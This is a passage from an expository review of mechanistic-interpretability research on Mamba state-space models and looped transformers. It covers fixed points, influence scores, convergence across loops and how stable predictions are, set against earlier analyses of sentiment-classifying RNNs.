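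Extending the eigenvalue range makes little difference on ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues trained Mamba models with 370 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 47.3% with the original range and 48.2% with the extended one, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 24.84 to 25.02. For DeltaNet, the extended range improved predictions on code and mathematics, where keeping track of changing values matters more.

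### What researchers have measured in Mamba

The convolution turns out to be essential in a small Mamba model that Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, trained to predict random sequences of zeros and ones. In the simplest version, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one, and each sequence has its own probabilities. The model therefore has to estimate them from the sequence it is reading. The best estimate that the next symbol is $j$ is

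$$\frac{n_j + \beta}{n + 2\beta}$$

where $n$ is how often the current symbol has occurred before and $n_j$ is how often $j$ came next. The constant $\beta$ describes how the researchers drew the probabilities. After 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, for example, the current symbol is 0. It has occurred three times before, and a 1 followed it twice. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of another 1 is 3/5.

A single-layer Mamba model learned to match this formula closely, but it failed without the convolution. A simplified model that kept the convolution but dropped the gates and other nonlinear functions did as well as the full one. When the next symbol depended on the last $k$ symbols, the convolution's window had to cover at least $k + 1$ symbols.

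The update equation suggests why. The layer has to count pairs such as "0 followed by 1", so it needs both symbols when it adds to its state. The convolution supplies the pair, and eigenvalues near 1 preserve the count. Like the sentiment networks, the layer accumulates information along slow directions, but its context comes from the convolution rather than from a displaced state. The experiment doesn't show how a model with many layers connects words that are further apart.

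*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) measures which tokens matter most in larger models, using an "influence score" computed in three Mamba models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. The score combines how strongly a token enters the state, how much of it later steps preserve, and how strongly the outputs depend on what remains. The eigenmode analysis of the sentiment networks multiplied the same three quantities. Late tokens scored much higher than early ones, even though early tokens have more later outputs to affect. Influence was concentrated in the middle and late layers.

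Content words scored higher than function words such as "the" in only one of the two larger models. Both models have the same number of parameters, so the difference must come from training, although Mabrok and Zafari describe the higher scores for content words as emerging with scale.

The influence score isn't suited to finding modifiers. It treats the matrices the model computed for a text as fixed and adds up the sizes of a token's contributions, ignoring their signs. "Not" matters mainly because it changes what other words contribute, so it could have a low score and still reverse the verdict of a sentence.

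In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found activations in Mamba that varied strongly across texts and whose removal made next-word prediction worse. Multiplying these activations by 5 or 2 while the model ran improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without retraining.

They interpret the selected activations as a bottleneck through which the model routes information. But in the Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the method selected 668 of 768 subspaces, or 87%, whereas the modifier subspace of the sentiment GRU had two or three dimensions. Intervening on most of a layer can show that the layer's scale matters, but not which part of it performs a particular function.

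None of these three studies repeats the modifier analysis. Researchers could first compare how "good" changes a Mamba model's prediction with and without an earlier "not", then add neutral words between "not" and "good". If the effect of "not" disappears once the gap exceeds the convolution window in the lowest layer, the model relies on that convolution. If the effect persists, researchers could delete the trace of "not" from one layer's state at a time to find where the model stores it.

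### Applying the same block again and again

Looped models are transformers, which process all the words of a text side by side. Each word has its own vector, and a mechanism called attention lets it take in information from the vectors of earlier words. An ordinary transformer passes these vectors through a stack of different layers. A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, so it can spend more computation on a text without having more weights. If $H_r$ contains the vectors of all the words after loop $r$, the update is

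$$H_{r+1} = S(H_r, E)$$

where $E$ encodes the text and is the same in every loop. Some models supply $E$ only at the start, while others feed it in again each time, which is called input injection.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) ran four such models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far the vectors at each loop were from those at loop 128.

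| Model | Layers in the block | Usual loops in training | Input injection | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No |
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The distance is 0 at loop 128 by definition, so the informative result is how early it becomes small. It became small quickly in three models, while Ouro's vectors kept drifting. Each layer in the block has its own fixed point, so the vectors go through the same cycle in every loop and look still only when one compares the same layer in successive loops.

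Blayney and colleagues also looked for individual tokens that never settle. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens kept oscillating or drifting, and a long system prompt raised this to 0.14%. In the retrofitted Llama, the figure rounded to zero. A token counted as settled if the cosine similarity to its final vector was at least 0.95 in 90% of the loops, which allows an angle of up to 18 degrees. This is far looser than the threshold for fixed points in the sentiment networks, so "settled" here means that a vector stays in the same region. The researchers set their thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages of unsettled tokens depend on them.

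Input injection seems to be the main reason the vectors settle. In randomly initialised models, leaving it out made every design unstable. Including it made most of them stable, except the one that normalises its vectors as Ouro does. For models without normalisation between loops, the update is a linear part, $A h + B e$, plus a nonlinear remainder. Without injection, $A$ is the identity matrix, so the linear part leaves $h$ unchanged. In the retrofitted Llama, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ has a magnitude of 0.48.

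The researchers tested the role of this number by training small Parcae models in which they could set it directly. Training used at most 16 loops. With a value of 0.25, the models' predictions remained equally good up to 128 loops. With a value of 1, the vectors kept growing and the predictions got worse after the 16th loop.

### A finished calculation, not a memory

A model with a single number as its state shows how these fixed points differ from a line attractor. Let each loop compute

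$$h \leftarrow 0.5\,h + e$$

where $e$ stands for the text. With $e = 1$, a state that starts at 0 goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2. A state that starts at 10 goes through 6, 4 and 3, also towards 2. With $e = 3$, both end at 6. The end point depends on the current input and retains nothing of the starting state. On a line attractor, a state at 10 would stay at 10 without input.

Forgetting the starting state is useful in a looped model. Huginn starts from random numbers, which should not affect the answer.

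The fixed point for a word reflects earlier words, because attention has brought in information from their vectors, but it doesn't carry that information forward in time. When another word arrives, the model runs its loops for that word, which gets its own fixed point and can use the earlier vectors directly. Those vectors don't change, because attention doesn't bring in information from later words. In "not good", the vector for "good" can therefore take in "not" through attention, and it still could if many words separated them. The model doesn't need a trace of "not" that survives from step to step, so the time constants measured in the GRU have no counterpart here.

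Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, build on the finding that most tokens settle. If the loops only approximate a fixed point, a model can solve for the fixed point directly. In their design, an ordinary transformer proposes an initial vector $y_0$ for each word, and a smaller network $T$ refines it until

$$y^* = T(y^*, y_0)$$

holds to within a tolerance. A standard numerical method finds $y^*$ in fewer steps than plain repetition. Training doesn't have to store the intermediate steps, so its memory use doesn't grow with their number. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that their model with 770 million parameters outperforms a standard transformer with 1.3 billion that trained on twice as many tokens.

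During training, the initial proposals moved closer to the fixed point. Afterwards, the researchers could remove the refinement step with little loss in performance. This would be impossible if the recurrence stored the text, as it does in a GRU or Mamba.

### When the answer settles before the state

A looped model's answer can stop changing while its vectors are still moving. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, study this in Huginn and Ouro with multiple-choice questions. They compare the score of each option at an intermediate loop with its score at the end. Here is an invented example:

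| Option | Intermediate score | Final score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| B | 4 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | +4 |

Every score changes by more than the 1-point gap between A and B, yet A scores highest both times. Most of the change is a rise shared by all three options, which doesn't affect the ranking. B, the closest competitor, gains less than A. C gains more than A but starts too far behind to overtake it.

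Luo and Yu turn this into a series of tests for whether an intermediate winner will stay ahead. The crudest test uses only the size of the largest change. The second removes the common rise, and the more precise tests also consider whether a change favours the winner and which competitor it helps. The answer qualifies as safe earlier under these more precise tests than under the second, by 22.5% to 34.4% of the total number of loops.

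The tests use the final scores, so they can be used to explain a completed run but not to decide when a model should stop. The main comparison covers only 32 questions from each of two benchmarks. It still shows that a stable answer is weak evidence for a fixed point. Ouro's vectors never settle, but its highest-ranked option can stay the same because the readout discards much of their movement.

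### Layers as time in Mamba

Mamba recurs over words, but one can also treat depth as time and follow a word's vector from layer to layer. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) does this for an idealised Mamba model with infinitely many layers, each of which changes the vectors only slightly, and examines where the vectors end up.

In a simplified version of the model, they prove that the vectors of nearly all texts converge to the vector of the first token or to its exact opposite. The proof assumes, among other things, that all layers have the same weights and that all entries of the state decay at the same rate. They also report that in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a trained language model, concentration on the first token increases with depth and dominates in the later layers.

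In this result, the word position stays fixed while the layer number increases. The result therefore doesn't mean that Mamba's hidden state returns to the first word as the model reads on, and it is unrelated to the sentiment GRU's emphasis on opening words.

The limit can't describe a working language model, because if every vector became the first token's vector or its opposite, the model could make only two different predictions, whatever the text. Farid points out that real models have between 6 and about 100 layers, so concepts such as attractors, which describe behaviour after unlimited time, need versions for a finite number of steps. For Mamba, that means measuring how close the vectors are to the first token's by the last layer, and how much information about the other words they still contain.
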